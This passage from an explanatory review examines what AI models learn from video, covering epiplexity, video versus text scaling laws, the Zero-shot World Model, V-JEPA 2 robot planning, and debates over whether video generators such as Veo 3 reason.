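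Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to separate what a model can learn from what it has to treat as chance. Suppose you want to send someone a dataset X in as few bits as possible. You could send a program P that predicts the data, followed by corrections for whatever it gets wrong. The total length is

|P| + log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. Among the programs that run within a fixed amount of computation, one makes this total as short as possible on average. Finzi and colleagues call the length of that program the data's epiplexity, and the average length of the corrections is the random part. In the film of the car, the hinges go into the program and the leaves go into the corrections.

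In experiments with models of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the most epiplexity (structure that a model can learn), records of chess games had less, and a collection of small color images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random. Estimates based on published scaling laws, for a trillion tokens each of text, images and video, also ranked text first. They ranked video below images of the same resolution, probably because its frames repeat much of the same content.

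This is the best available explanation of why a byte of text teaches more than a byte of video, but the difference isn't fixed. Turning images into codes before training, as the Toto team did, raised their epiplexity considerably. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity counts everything a model learns, whether or not it is relevant to a particular task.

An experiment by Tong and colleagues shows why the relevance of training data to the task matters. They trained models to predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement, then used the predictions to plan a route. Replacing half of the navigation data with ordinary video improved the planning more than replacing it with text or captioned images.

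People discard most of what they see, too. *Vision* (2025) reports that the retina sends the brain about a megabyte per second, of which observers recognize only about 40 bits. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites Zheng and Meister's estimate that people use about 10 bits of information per second to perform a task such as typing. Over 16,000 hours, that comes to 72 megabytes, but this total doesn't measure how much a child learns from, because a brain could learn how shadows fall without the child ever noticing a shadow. Training models on recordings of what children see is a more direct test.

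### How prediction improves with scale

Researchers call the error in training by prediction the loss. As models grow, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the same formula to images, video and mathematics problems:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation, and x₀ is a constant. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large x became, because some of the data is unpredictable. The rest of the loss is avoidable, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as x grows. Ten times as much computation reduces the avoidable loss by 28% if α is 0.14 and by 10% if α is 0.048.

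Those two exponents are Henighan and colleagues' figures for video and text, so video seems to improve much faster. Rajasegaran and colleagues concluded that video models improve more slowly. The loss of their video model, Toto, fell with computation to the power of −0.038, compared with −0.048 for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Ten times as much computation would reduce Toto's loss by 8% and GPT-3's by 10%. Rajasegaran and colleagues caution that the two aren't directly comparable.

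The disagreement seems to come mainly from the treatment of L∞, the unavoidable loss. Henighan and colleagues subtracted it for video but couldn't estimate it for text, and Rajasegaran and colleagues didn't subtract it for either. At about 9 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training computation, Henighan and colleagues' formula for video gives an unavoidable loss of 0.95 and an avoidable loss of 0.31. Ten times as much computation cuts the avoidable loss by 28%, to 0.22, but cuts the total by only 7%, from 1.26 to 1.17, which is close to the Toto result. The exponents therefore don't show that video is inherently faster or slower to learn from than text.

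Another pair of exponents describes how the best amount of training data grows with computation. Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes with the same amount of computation, found the size with the lowest loss, and repeated this with larger amounts of computation. The best amount of data grew as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision, where C is the computation. With 100 times as much computation, a developer would want about 11 times as much text but 18 times as much visual data. The best ratio of visual data to text would be 51 times higher for a model with a trillion parameters than for one with a billion. A design that activates only part of the network for each token reduced the difference between the exponents from 0.10 to 0.05.

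Tong and colleagues measured visual loss on still images, but *HunyuanVideo* (2024) reports almost the same exponent, 0.63, for a model that generates video from text. Tong and colleagues' model also relied on text, because its image encoder had learned from images paired with text.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) got a different result with raw pixels. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, they trained models at Google DeepMind to predict small images one pixel at a time. The best amount of data grew only as C^0.45, where C is training compute, although the models needed over 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for a language model. The amount of visual data a model needs thus depends on how the images are encoded and what the model is trained to predict.

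### What a lower loss says about capability

A video model's loss can't be compared directly with a language model's, because predicting codes for image patches is a different task from predicting words. Among models trained on the same kind of data, lower loss usually goes with better performance on closely related tasks. For example, as the video model Toto grew from 120 million to 1.1 billion parameters, its loss fell and its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 75.3% at naming objects in photos and from 59.3% to 74.4% at recognizing actions in videos.

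The curve can also flatten while a model is still learning something useful. Henighan and colleagues trained image models of increasing size to predict pixels, then trained them further to classify photos. Classification kept improving smoothly even after the pixel-prediction loss had almost stopped falling. Most of that loss came from unpredictable detail, so a large improvement in recognizing objects could lower the total only slightly.

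But a lower loss sometimes brings no benefit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes models trained on the same chess games in two different orders. Some saw the moves before the final position, and others saw the final position first and had to work out the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict, yet the models trained on it were later much better at judging which player was ahead, and equally good at chess puzzles. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reports that in models trained on both images and text, lower visual loss didn't lead to better scores on visual tests.

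Visual training doesn't seem to do much for other abilities either. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched training runs with and without the visual content. Average scores on 15 text tests, including mathematics, logic and coding, were almost the same at every model size, although the models trained with images did better on coding and common sense. Tong and colleagues likewise found that adding visual data barely affected language performance, while adding text improved image generation. Part of that improvement may come from better understanding of the written prompts. These models had plenty of text to learn reasoning from, so the results don't show what a model would learn from vision alone.

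A falling loss on video shows that a model is getting better at predicting video. The model might be learning how hinges work, what people intend or how leaves move, and only separate tests can show which.

### Data, computation or the training objective?

Video is plentiful. Rajasegaran and colleagues cite figures of 156 million hours on YouTube and 30,000 more uploaded every hour. These can't both be right, because uploads at that rate would reach 156 million hours in about seven months. The total is probably too low. Even that total, at one frame per second and 256 codes per frame, would give 144 trillion codes, nearly five times the 30 trillion tokens of text. Toto used only about 100,000 hours.

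The computation would also be feasible. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters could process all those codes once for about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about six times the figure Finzi and colleagues give for Llama 3 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024. The total depends on how much detail the model needs. At one frame per second it would miss a person catching a ball, and at 128 by 128 pixels it couldn't read most labels. Using all 30 frames per second would take 30 times as much computation, and sharper frames would add to that.

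Yan and colleagues' forecast gives an idea of how much the training method matters. They estimate that a model predicting one pixel at a time would need 10²⁴ FLOP to exceed 80% accuracy at naming the main object in a photo. It would need only about half a billion images, not many more than the 300 million they already had, so they conclude that computation is the bottleneck. Their scaling law was accurate over a short range. For a model trained with five times their earlier computation, it predicted 46.39% accuracy, and the model achieved 46.41%. But the forecast is for a model that would take thousands of times more computation than any they trained.

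Two older methods reach similar accuracy with far less computation. MAE hides most of an image and trains a network to fill in the missing patches, which takes 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DINO trains a network to give similar summaries to different crops of the same picture, which takes 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If Yan and colleagues' forecast is right, predicting single pixels takes about 2,000 times as much computation as MAE and 5,000 times as much as DINO. Working with patches instead of single pixels saves computation by making the sequences much shorter. Ignoring visual detail doesn't explain all of the savings, because MAE still predicts pixels.

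The choice of image codes also matters. In Rajasegaran's supplement, replacing Toto's codes with ones that preserve more detail raised a 280-million-parameter model's accuracy at naming objects from 64.4% to 73.8%. Then making the model about four times larger added only another 5 percentage points.

The main obstacles to learning from video seem to be the training objective and the way engineers encode the frames. The amount of video is not a serious constraint. The computation needed can vary by a factor of thousands depending on the method, although the evidence for this comes from recognizing objects in images. A better objective could help a model ignore details such as leaves and learn about mechanisms such as hinges, but it couldn't recover reasoning that left no trace in the footage.

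## What do models trained only on video learn to do?

If the training objective matters more than the amount of video, it makes sense to examine models with good objectives. Researchers mainly train models on unlabeled video by having them predict missing pixels, predict a summary of a missing region, or work out what action turned one frame into the next.

### Three ways to learn from unlabeled video

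Predicting pixels is the simplest approach. It penalizes a misplaced leaf as much as a misplaced cup, but the output is a picture, so researchers can change the input slightly and see how the prediction changes.

Assran and colleagues had V-JEPA 2 predict summaries instead. They cut each clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels square, removed some of the blocks, and minimized

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

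Here x is the clip with blocks missing and y is the full clip. E is the encoder, which turns each block into a list of numbers, and Ē is its slowly changing copy. P predicts the lists for the missing blocks, and Δ gives the positions of those blocks. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted lists and the correct ones. If a leaf's movement is unpredictable, the encoder can reduce the error by leaving the leaf out of its lists. The drawback is that the output isn't a picture, so researchers usually train another small network to find out what the lists contain.

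The third method infers the actions that video doesn't record. Google DeepMind's Genie, released in 2024, learned from footage of two-dimensional platform games without a record of which buttons the players pressed. One network took the past frames and the next frame and chose one of eight codes. A second network had to reconstruct the next frame from only the past frames and the code. Training adjusted both networks to reduce the reconstruction error.

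A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, far too few to describe a frame, so a useful code has to carry whatever the past frames leave most uncertain. In a platform game, that is usually whether the character jumps, runs or stands still, so the codes come to work like buttons. They are called latent actions because the model infers them without any record of them. The two networks that find the codes are used only for that. A separate network learns to predict the next frame from the past frames and a code, and a person can play the game it generates by picking a code at each step.

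Latent actions have no names, so someone has to try each code to learn what it does. A robot would also need some recordings with real commands to connect the codes to its motors. Ordinary video is harder to learn from than a platform game because the least predictable change in the next frame may be a camera movement or, in a busy kitchen, somebody else's arm. Researchers still use latent actions for robots, for example in Motus, a world model from 2026.

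Zidan and colleagues credit Ha and Schmidhuber with reviving world models in 2018 by showing that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation that a neural network had learned to generate. In 2023, Yutong Bai and colleagues trained a "large vision model" to predict the next piece of an image sequence, using 420 billion image tokens and no text. Its tasks were all visual, and users set them through in-context learning, by showing the model a few pictures, each followed by the desired output (such as a depth map), and then a new picture. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first V-JEPA, which learned only by predicting summaries and was better than large image models at tasks that depend on fine details of movement.

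### How the Zero-shot World Model works

The Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), which Aw and colleagues at Stanford released in April 2026, predicts pixels. It receives one whole frame and a tenth of the patches from a slightly later one, and training minimizes the average of

‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m)‖²

where f₁ and f₂ are the two frames, m is the visible tenth of f₂, and Ψ is the model. The visible patches are chosen at random each time.

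A few patches of the second frame are enough to show most of what has moved. In a test on 100 clips, revealing 1% of that frame reduced the error on the remaining patches by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 90%. Hiding different amounts of the two frames during training is also important. A version trained with 90% of both frames hidden was 72% accurate at judging depth, down from 94%.

Once training is over, the researchers extract answers without changing the parameters. They make a small change to the input x, compare the predictions with and without the change, and reduce the difference to an answer:

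x′ = perturb(x)

d = compare(Ψ(x), Ψ(x′))

answer = aggregate(d)

The simplest use is to track a point from one frame to the next. The researchers paint a small white dot on the point in the first frame, run the model with and without the dot, and subtract one prediction from the other. The largest difference appears where the point has moved.

Finding the outline of an object takes more steps. Suppose the input is a single photo of a cup on a table.

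1. The researchers copy a patch of the cup and place it 25 to 35 pixels away in an otherwise hidden second frame. They also reveal the corners of the photo, unmoved, to signal that the camera is still.
2. The model fills in the rest of the second frame. If it has learned that cups move as a unit, it draws the whole cup in the new position and leaves the table where it was.
3. The researchers use the white-dot method to measure how far each point moved between the photo and the imagined frame.
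4. They mark the points that moved more than a threshold amount. These should cover the cup and nothing else.
5. They repeat this for eight directions and combine the results into one outline.

Steps 1 and 2 are the perturbation, step 3 is the comparison, and steps 4 and 5 are the aggregation. Without the fixed corners, the model could treat the moved patch as a camera movement and shift the whole scene.

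To estimate depth, the researchers track how far a point shifts between photos from two side-by-side cameras, since nearer points shift more. To test physical understanding, they show the model where a hand ends up and have it draw what happens to the objects the hand touched.

### How ZWM compares with supervised systems

The version called BabyZWM learned from the 868 hours of children's footage, about three months of waking life. Most of the children were between five months and three years old. The larger of its two sizes has a billion parameters and took about a day to train on 64 graphics processors. Aw and colleagues compared it with supervised systems, which train on examples labeled with the correct answers.

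| Test | BabyZWM, 1 billion parameters | Comparison systems |
|---|---|---|
| Following points between two frames | 65.0% | DPFlow 62.5%; CoTracker3 58.0% |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 89.3% | MiDaS-CNN 88.3%; FoundationStereo 100% |
| Outlining objects (overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1) | 0.50 | Mask2Former 0.51; SAM2 0.62 |
| Predicting short physical interactions | 95% | V-JEPA 2 96% (not supervised) |

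These scores are impressive for a model that never saw a correct answer, but the two-frame limit suits BabyZWM, which was trained on pairs of frames. CoTracker3 normally uses a whole video, and its score rises to 74.5% when it does. However, most of the test frames were much further apart than those BabyZWM had trained on.

In the depth test, BabyZWM had photos from two cameras, while MiDaS-CNN had only one photo. FoundationStereo, the supervised system that also used two photos, made no mistakes. The test had only 103 examples, so each answer changes the score by about one percentage point. The smaller BabyZWM scored 94.2%, which suggests that the larger one's lower score may be partly due to chance.

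The outline test counts anything that holds together physically as an object. This is close to the principle behind ZWM's method, and some of the same researchers designed the test. It suits Mask2Former less well, because that model learned to outline things in named categories. DINOv3, an image model that also trains without labels, scored 0.48 with the same image size as BabyZWM and 0.57 with sharper images, so ZWM's method isn't the only way to learn about objects without labels.

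To test physical interactions, the researchers built a new set of 100 pairs of frames in which a hand moves one or two objects. In some, one object pushes another. In others, the hand removes a support or moves the bottom object in a stack. A prediction passes under a lenient standard if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame. A stricter measure required the object's predicted movement to be within 50% of the real movement. The larger BabyZWM passed 98% of the time when a single object had to hold together, but only 83% to 84% of the time when one object supported another.

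A model trained on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded when the child was 9 to 30 months old, did about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks. This was true even when the model saw each clip only once and in roughly the order the child had. One child's surroundings were apparently varied enough for a model to learn how objects look and move in many other places.

This result depended heavily on the method. When Aw and colleagues trained a V-JEPA 2 model on the 868 hours of children's video, it scored only 37% on the physical interactions, compared with 96% for the version trained on internet video. More varied data helped ZWM too. Training on about 7,000 hours of mixed video raised the billion-parameter model's scores to 74.0% for following points and 0.61 for outlines.

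### What ZWM's tests leave out

The physical test doesn't cover object permanence, the understanding that a toy still exists when it is behind a cushion. Aw and colleagues left it out because a model could fail simply for lack of memory. That is a sensible way to isolate physical prediction, but ZWM does lack memory. It sees only two frames, so it couldn't keep track of a toy that had been out of sight for a minute.

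The main test doesn't cover weight either. In a separate trial with 12 scenes, BabyZWM predicted that a light object would stop against a heavy one and that a heavy object would push a light one along. The researchers describe this trial as preliminary and didn't score it. ZWM also gives only one prediction, so when several outcomes are possible, it produces a blurry average of them. It has no names for objects, no goals and no way to choose an action.

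The biggest reservation about ZWM's breadth is that people wrote a separate procedure for each task. Aw and colleagues compare these procedures to chatbot prompts that describe a task without giving examples. They also suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain. The comparison with prompts is partly fair, because any system has to be given its task somehow. But a chatbot user can write a new instruction in a few seconds, while a ZWM user has to work out how to express the task as a change to some patches.

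The procedures also contribute to the scores. When the researchers kept the same trained model but used a standard method of matching similar patches instead, the smaller BabyZWM's accuracy at following points fell from 62% to 53%. Moving patches is a natural way to find out what would happen if an object moved, but it's hard to see how it could be used to answer abstract questions, such as whether a number is prime.

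### What V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours

V-JEPA 2 used over a thousand times as much video as BabyZWM. Assran and colleagues trained its encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on 22 million clips and photos. From the largest collection, which came from YouTube, they kept only scenes that resembled the clips in four smaller datasets of human actions. This filtering raised a smaller model's average score by 1.4 percentage points. Some of the tests came from the same four datasets, so the training data favored the kinds of activity that the tests measure.

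To test recognition, the team froze the encoder and trained a small network on labeled examples to sort the encoder's output into categories. On Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people doing things to objects, V-JEPA 2 identified the right action 77.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the Perception Encoder, which learned from images and captions. But on ImageNet, where the task is to name the main object in a photo, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%, below the 88.0% of SigLIP2, another model trained with captions.

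This suggests that video is better for learning how things move and captions are better for learning what things are. The comparison is imperfect because the models were trained on different data and the caption-trained ones process each frame separately.

V-JEPA 2 can also predict people's actions. In one test, the model is given video of someone cooking, and a small trained network makes five guesses at the next action one second before it starts. The correct action was among the guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. The best earlier system, which included a language model and had eight times as many parameters, scored 27.6%. Some of the wrong guesses were plausible, such as putting down a packet of spices when the person was holding a packet of tea. Predictions further ahead were less accurate, and all the videos came from kitchens.

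### Planning on real robots

The encoder learned from video, so it had no information about what a robot's commands do. Assran and colleagues froze it and trained a second network of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from *DROID*. This network predicted the encoder's summary of the next frame from the summary of the current frame, the position of the robot's hand and the hand's next movement. The recordings included failed attempts because these also show what a movement does.

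Given a photo of the desired result, the planner looked for a movement a that minimized

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the position of the robot's hand, z is the summary of the current camera image and z_g is the summary of the goal photo. It tried 800 random movements, predicted the result of each, and drew new candidates close to the best ones. After ten rounds, the robot made the winning movement, took a new picture and started again. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan.

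The team tested the model in two labs that had contributed no data to *DROID*, with ten attempts at each task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained on more than a million recorded attempts and then on all of *DROID*.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
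| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Knowledge from passive video clearly helped with action, since 62 hours of robot data would be very little to learn from alone. The team also adapted Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and never managed to pick up an object and place it. This supports LeCun's case for predicting summaries, although the team let Cosmos consider only a tenth as many movements as the other model because it was so slow.

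On the longer tasks, a person did much of the planning by supplying photos of the intermediate steps. To pick up a cup and place it, the planner needed three photos: one of the robot gripping the cup, one of the cup near its destination and one of the cup in place. A photo of the final result alone wouldn't have been enough, because the robot first has to reach for the cup, and reaching doesn't make the scene look more like that photo.

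The robot's performance also depended on the position of its camera. The model had to infer directions from the image, often with the robot's base out of view, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

### Answering questions requires a language model

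V-JEPA 2 can't answer questions about videos by itself. Assran and colleagues combined its encoder with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and trained the combination on 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. The combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest.

A smaller experiment shows the encoder's contribution more clearly. The team connected several frozen encoders to the same language model and trained each combination on the same 18 million examples. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 over seven tests, compared with 49.1 for the Perception Encoder and 48.1 for SigLIP2. The largest gains were on questions about the order and timing of events. An encoder can therefore learn information from silent video that helps answer questions, although the ability to understand a question and compose an answer came from text.

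### Successors in 2026

The V-JEPA family has grown quickly. In March 2026, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, including LeCun, released V-JEPA 2.1, which is designed to give more useful descriptions of each small region of a video. *LeVJEPA* (2026) aims to make this kind of training more efficient and to remove "the heuristics", the tricks developers use to keep it stable.

Two other projects concern planning and control. *H-JEPA* (2026) studies hierarchical world models, which predict at several levels of detail. A high-level prediction might cover getting a cup to the sink, while a lower-level one covers the next movement of the hand. Assran and colleagues had named such models as a promising way to do longer tasks without intermediate photos. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) uses V-JEPA's summaries as the basis for models that predict both the world and a robot's actions. These projects aim to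 make video models better at seeing, planning and moving, not at mathematics or other abstract subjects.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), has $1.03 billion to pursue the same approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Michael Rabbat, who helped create V-JEPA 2 and now leads its work on world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but it hasn't announced a product that would show how far the approach can go.

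### How broad are these models?

Before judging breadth, it helps to separate what the models learned from video from what they learned from language.

| System | Language exposure | How language entered |
|---|---|---|
| BabyZWM | Incidental | Any print in view of the children's cameras; no sound |
| V-JEPA 2 encoder | Incidental | Writing in YouTube videos and photos; no sound |
| V-JEPA 2 in recognition tests | Supplied | Category labels train the small network added for each test |
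| V-JEPA 2 robot planner | Incidental | Through the encoder; the team ignored the written instructions in *DROID* |
| V-JEPA 2 answering questions | Inherited | Through the language model, which also trained on captions |
| Genie | Incidental | Scores and menus in game footage |

The systems with only incidental exposure can follow movement, judge depth, separate objects, predict simple collisions and guide a robot arm. ZWM does the first four with a single set of parameters. Of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, these results give strong evidence of perception. They give weaker evidence of planning, because the robot needed intermediate photos, and of social cognition, because anticipating a cook's next action may depend more on habits than on intentions. None of these experiments tests long-term memory, logical reasoning or mathematics.

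They also don't show that video models can't learn such things. BabyZWM and V-JEPA 2 have at most about a billion parameters each, tiny by the standards of current language models, and their designers were trying to solve visual and physical problems. V-JEPA 2's average recognition score was still rising with size, gaining 1.5 percentage points between 300 million and a billion parameters, but better action recognition isn't evidence of a new kind of ability.

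But size alone doesn't explain the difference in breadth. GPT-2, released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, could already attempt summaries, translations and questions about a passage, though badly. Users could describe all of these tasks in text, the medium the model had learned from. Video-only models have no equally flexible way to receive a task. Bai and colleagues' example pictures come closest, but they work only for tasks whose answers can be drawn. Most commercial video generators accept written prompts instead, so their training has to include language.

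## Do video generators reason, and does language do the work?

Video generators can attempt any task that someone can describe in a few sentences and show in a short clip. BabyZWM and V-JEPA 2 lack this flexibility. Some video generators also solve mazes and simple puzzles without having trained for it. If they learned to do this from video, models can learn more from video than perception and physical prediction. But developers also train video generators on captions, so their ability to solve puzzles may depend on language.

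### How a text-to-video model works

*StrucPhysVideo* (2026) describes each part of a typical system, starting with video clips with written captions. A caption such as "a robot handles a cup" doesn't specify which cup, or whether the robot pushes or lifts it. The paper's captions therefore list the objects, describe the actions in order, and distinguish the objects' movement from the camera's.

A text encoder turns each caption into lists of numbers. StrucPhysVideo's encoder is Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model already trained on text and images. The network that generates the video has about 30 billion parameters, so it is roughly the same size as the encoder.

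Another network compresses the clip into a smaller array of numbers, z₀. During training, the engineers mix z₀ with random noise ε:

z_τ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τε

When τ is 0 the clip is clean, and when τ is 1 only noise remains. The generator v receives the mixture z_τ, the noise level τ, and c, which stands for the encoded caption and first frame. Training minimizes

‖v(z_τ, τ, c) − (ε − z₀)‖²

so the generator learns to predict the difference between the noise and the clean clip. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small part of the predicted difference. Wan 2.1, an open video generator, does this in 50 steps. StrucPhysVideo keeps the first frame clean throughout, so the video continues from the user's picture.

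A caption makes the prediction easier. If a clip begins with a red cup on a table, someone might lift the cup, push it or leave it alone. The caption "a hand lifts the red cup" rules out most of these futures, so the generator makes smaller errors if it learns what lifting looks like. Developers can also strengthen the prompt's effect when the model generates a video. The model makes one prediction with the prompt, v_c, and one without it, v₀, and then uses

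v₀ + s(v_c − v₀)

where a value of s above 1 exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes.

Captions supply a system like this with exposure to language, and it inherits more through its text encoder. Leaving the prompt blank doesn't remove that exposure. One version of StrucPhysVideo takes robot commands and an empty prompt, but it was built from the model that had learned from captions.

### What Veo 3 did without special training

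The best-known evidence that video generators can reason comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., September 2025). The researchers made 18,384 videos with the company's generator Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. For each video, they gave the model a picture and a written instruction, and it produced eight seconds of video that began with the picture.

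The team first tried 62 tasks, generated 12 videos for each, and judged success themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photo and showed two robot hands opening a jar in all 12 attempts. It completed a small Sudoku in eight attempts and drove a toy robot to a blue area in seven. It led a mouse through a maze to cheese in only two, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one. The researchers take any success rate above zero as a sign that a model can do the task, which is a generous standard because a single success in 12 could be luck.

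They also tested seven tasks more systematically, usually with ten attempts at each problem. Some of the scores below come from the best frame of the best attempt, which a user couldn't identify without already knowing the answer.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges in a photo (0 to 1) | 0.77 | Best specialized model 0.90 |
| Outlining objects (overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.74 | Nano Banana, Google's image editor, 0.73 |
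| Lining up the right number of animals | 93% | Random guessing 69% |
| Solving a maze on a 5-by-5 grid | 78% | Veo 2 14% |

The photos contained between one and nine animals, so ten random guesses would include the right number 69% of the time. Veo 2 did about as well.

The maze test is the clearest example of apparent reasoning. Veo 3 receives a picture of a maze with white paths and black walls, a red circle at the start and a green one at the goal, along with a prompt to generate a video in which the red circle slides along the white path and stops on the green circle. Software tracks the red circle frame by frame and rejects the video if the circle crosses a wall or the goal moves. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeded in only about one attempt in seven would get the same score, so the result shows that Veo 3 can find a route but not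 that it does so reliably.

Wiedemer and colleagues compare this to chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In what they call "chain-of-frames", each frame is a step, and the model works through the maze as the circle moves. Nano Banana, which has to draw the whole route in one picture, did as well as Veo 3 or better on rectangular mazes but failed every irregular one. So a model doesn't need to work frame by frame to solve rectangular mazes, though doing so may help with irregular ones.

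Veo 3 was much weaker on more abstract tasks. In one test, the model was given an example of one object changing and had to change another in the same way. It could copy a change of color or size, but scored below chance on rotations and reflections. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts made these scores worse, so the errors were systematic. It also failed to find the word "CHEAT" in a grid of letters, solve a set of linear equations, and plan how to move a sofa between rooms.

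*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* concluded that video models were becoming general-purpose models for vision, much as language models had become for text. The abstract of the 2026 conference version says only that they "may be on a path" to this.

### Which part of the system solved the puzzle?

Google's interface passes each request through a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or clarifies the instruction before the video generator receives it. A rewriter given an image of an unfinished Sudoku might solve it and put the missing numbers in the new prompt, so the generator would only have to draw them. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks, including Sudoku.

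To check how much this mattered, they gave the input pictures for three tasks directly to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's language models. It couldn't reliably solve the mazes, navigate the robot or complete the symmetrical pattern. Part of the difficulty with the mazes was reading the picture. When the researchers gave it the mazes as text, Gemini beat Veo 3 on the small ones but fell behind on 9-by-9 grids.

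This is good evidence that the rewriter didn't solve the mazes, but it covers only three of the tasks. Running Veo 3 with the rewriter switched off would have been a more direct test, but the researchers don't report doing so. Their control also can't measure how much Veo 3's abilities depend on the captions used to train it.

In September 2026, Luo, Liu and colleagues showed in *From Evaluation to Enhancement* that rewriting prompts substantially improved several video generators' results without any change to the generators. The team, which included researchers at Kling, a Chinese video generator, first wrote 380 problems of 38 kinds, including arithmetic, mazes and social customs. Leading generators produced attractive videos but consistently failed problems that depended on logic or strict rules. The researchers then trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to analyze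 the first frame, work out the rules and the desired result, and write a better prompt.

A better prompt can't fix every mistake a video generator makes. *VChain* (2025), which guides a generator with a model trained on text and images, found that written reasoning alone didn't correct the generator's mistakes about physics. The generator also needed pictures of the intermediate steps, because words don't specify exactly what a splash looks like. Language models can therefore help most with problems whose answers are easy to write down. A language model that rewrites prompts can give the whole solution to a Sudoku in a few numbers, but it would struggle to describe a winding route precisely enough for a generator to draw it.

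The wording of a prompt affects results even when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 ten versions of the instruction for the symmetry task. On random patterns, the best version succeeded on the first attempt 68% of the time. Another version, which called the model a "master symmetry solver" and clearly asked it to mirror the pattern, succeeded only 8% of the time. A failure can therefore mean that the model misunderstood the request, so its score may understate its reasoning ability.

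### Less favorable tests

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, reached a more negative conclusion than the Veo 3 study had a month earlier. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting and medical images. The prompts avoid hinting at the answers. Each model made six videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4 on five criteria, including how well they followed the instructions and how stable the picture was.

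OpenAI's Sora 2 did best, with an average of 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 scored 1.45. Sora 2 also did best at following instructions, but with a score of only 0.59. The models did much better on visual stability. They could usually show a short, simple movement correctly, but in a more detailed study, Veo 3 almost always failed at long routes with many branches. When asked to manipulate a cucumber in the scene, it generated a new one instead. The researchers concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) similarly warns of an "Illusion of Reasoning" in videos that look logical but fail closer checks.

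The two studies' results differ partly because of scoring. Wiedemer and colleagues often counted the best of ten attempts, while Guo and colleagues averaged six. MME-CoF's grading also penalizes a video that reaches the right answer in an unexpected way or with a shaky camera. The two sets of results are compatible if video generators can solve short visual problems sometimes but not reliably.

### How the answer forms as the noise disappears

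In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest that video generators reason over the successive steps that remove noise from a video, rather than frame by frame as had been thought. The researchers call this a "chain of steps." Many video generators process all the frames together at each step, so the end of the video takes shape at the same time as the beginning.

To see the process, the researchers used the model's prediction at each step to estimate the finished video. In a maze, the early estimates showed several faint routes. Over the next steps, the wrong routes faded and one became clear. In tic-tac-toe, the early estimates highlighted several squares and later ones highlighted only one. The researchers found a similar pattern in 72% of 200 examples, and most of the others were simpler problems.

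They also replaced the entire video with noise at a single step, which reduced the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, with the greatest damage around steps 20 to 30. Replacing a single frame with noise at every step did much less harm, but it left the neighboring frames intact, so the model could use them to restore the missing one. The experiment shows that the frames develop together, but it isn't an equal comparison between frames and steps.

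The faint, overlapping routes would appear whether or not the model is reasoning, because a model trained to minimize squared error averages the possible outcomes when it is uncertain, as ZWM does. Wang, Cai and colleagues reply that, unlike ordinary blur, the routes are coherent and fit the task. This suggests that the model represents sensible options, but only its final answers can show whether it chooses well among them.

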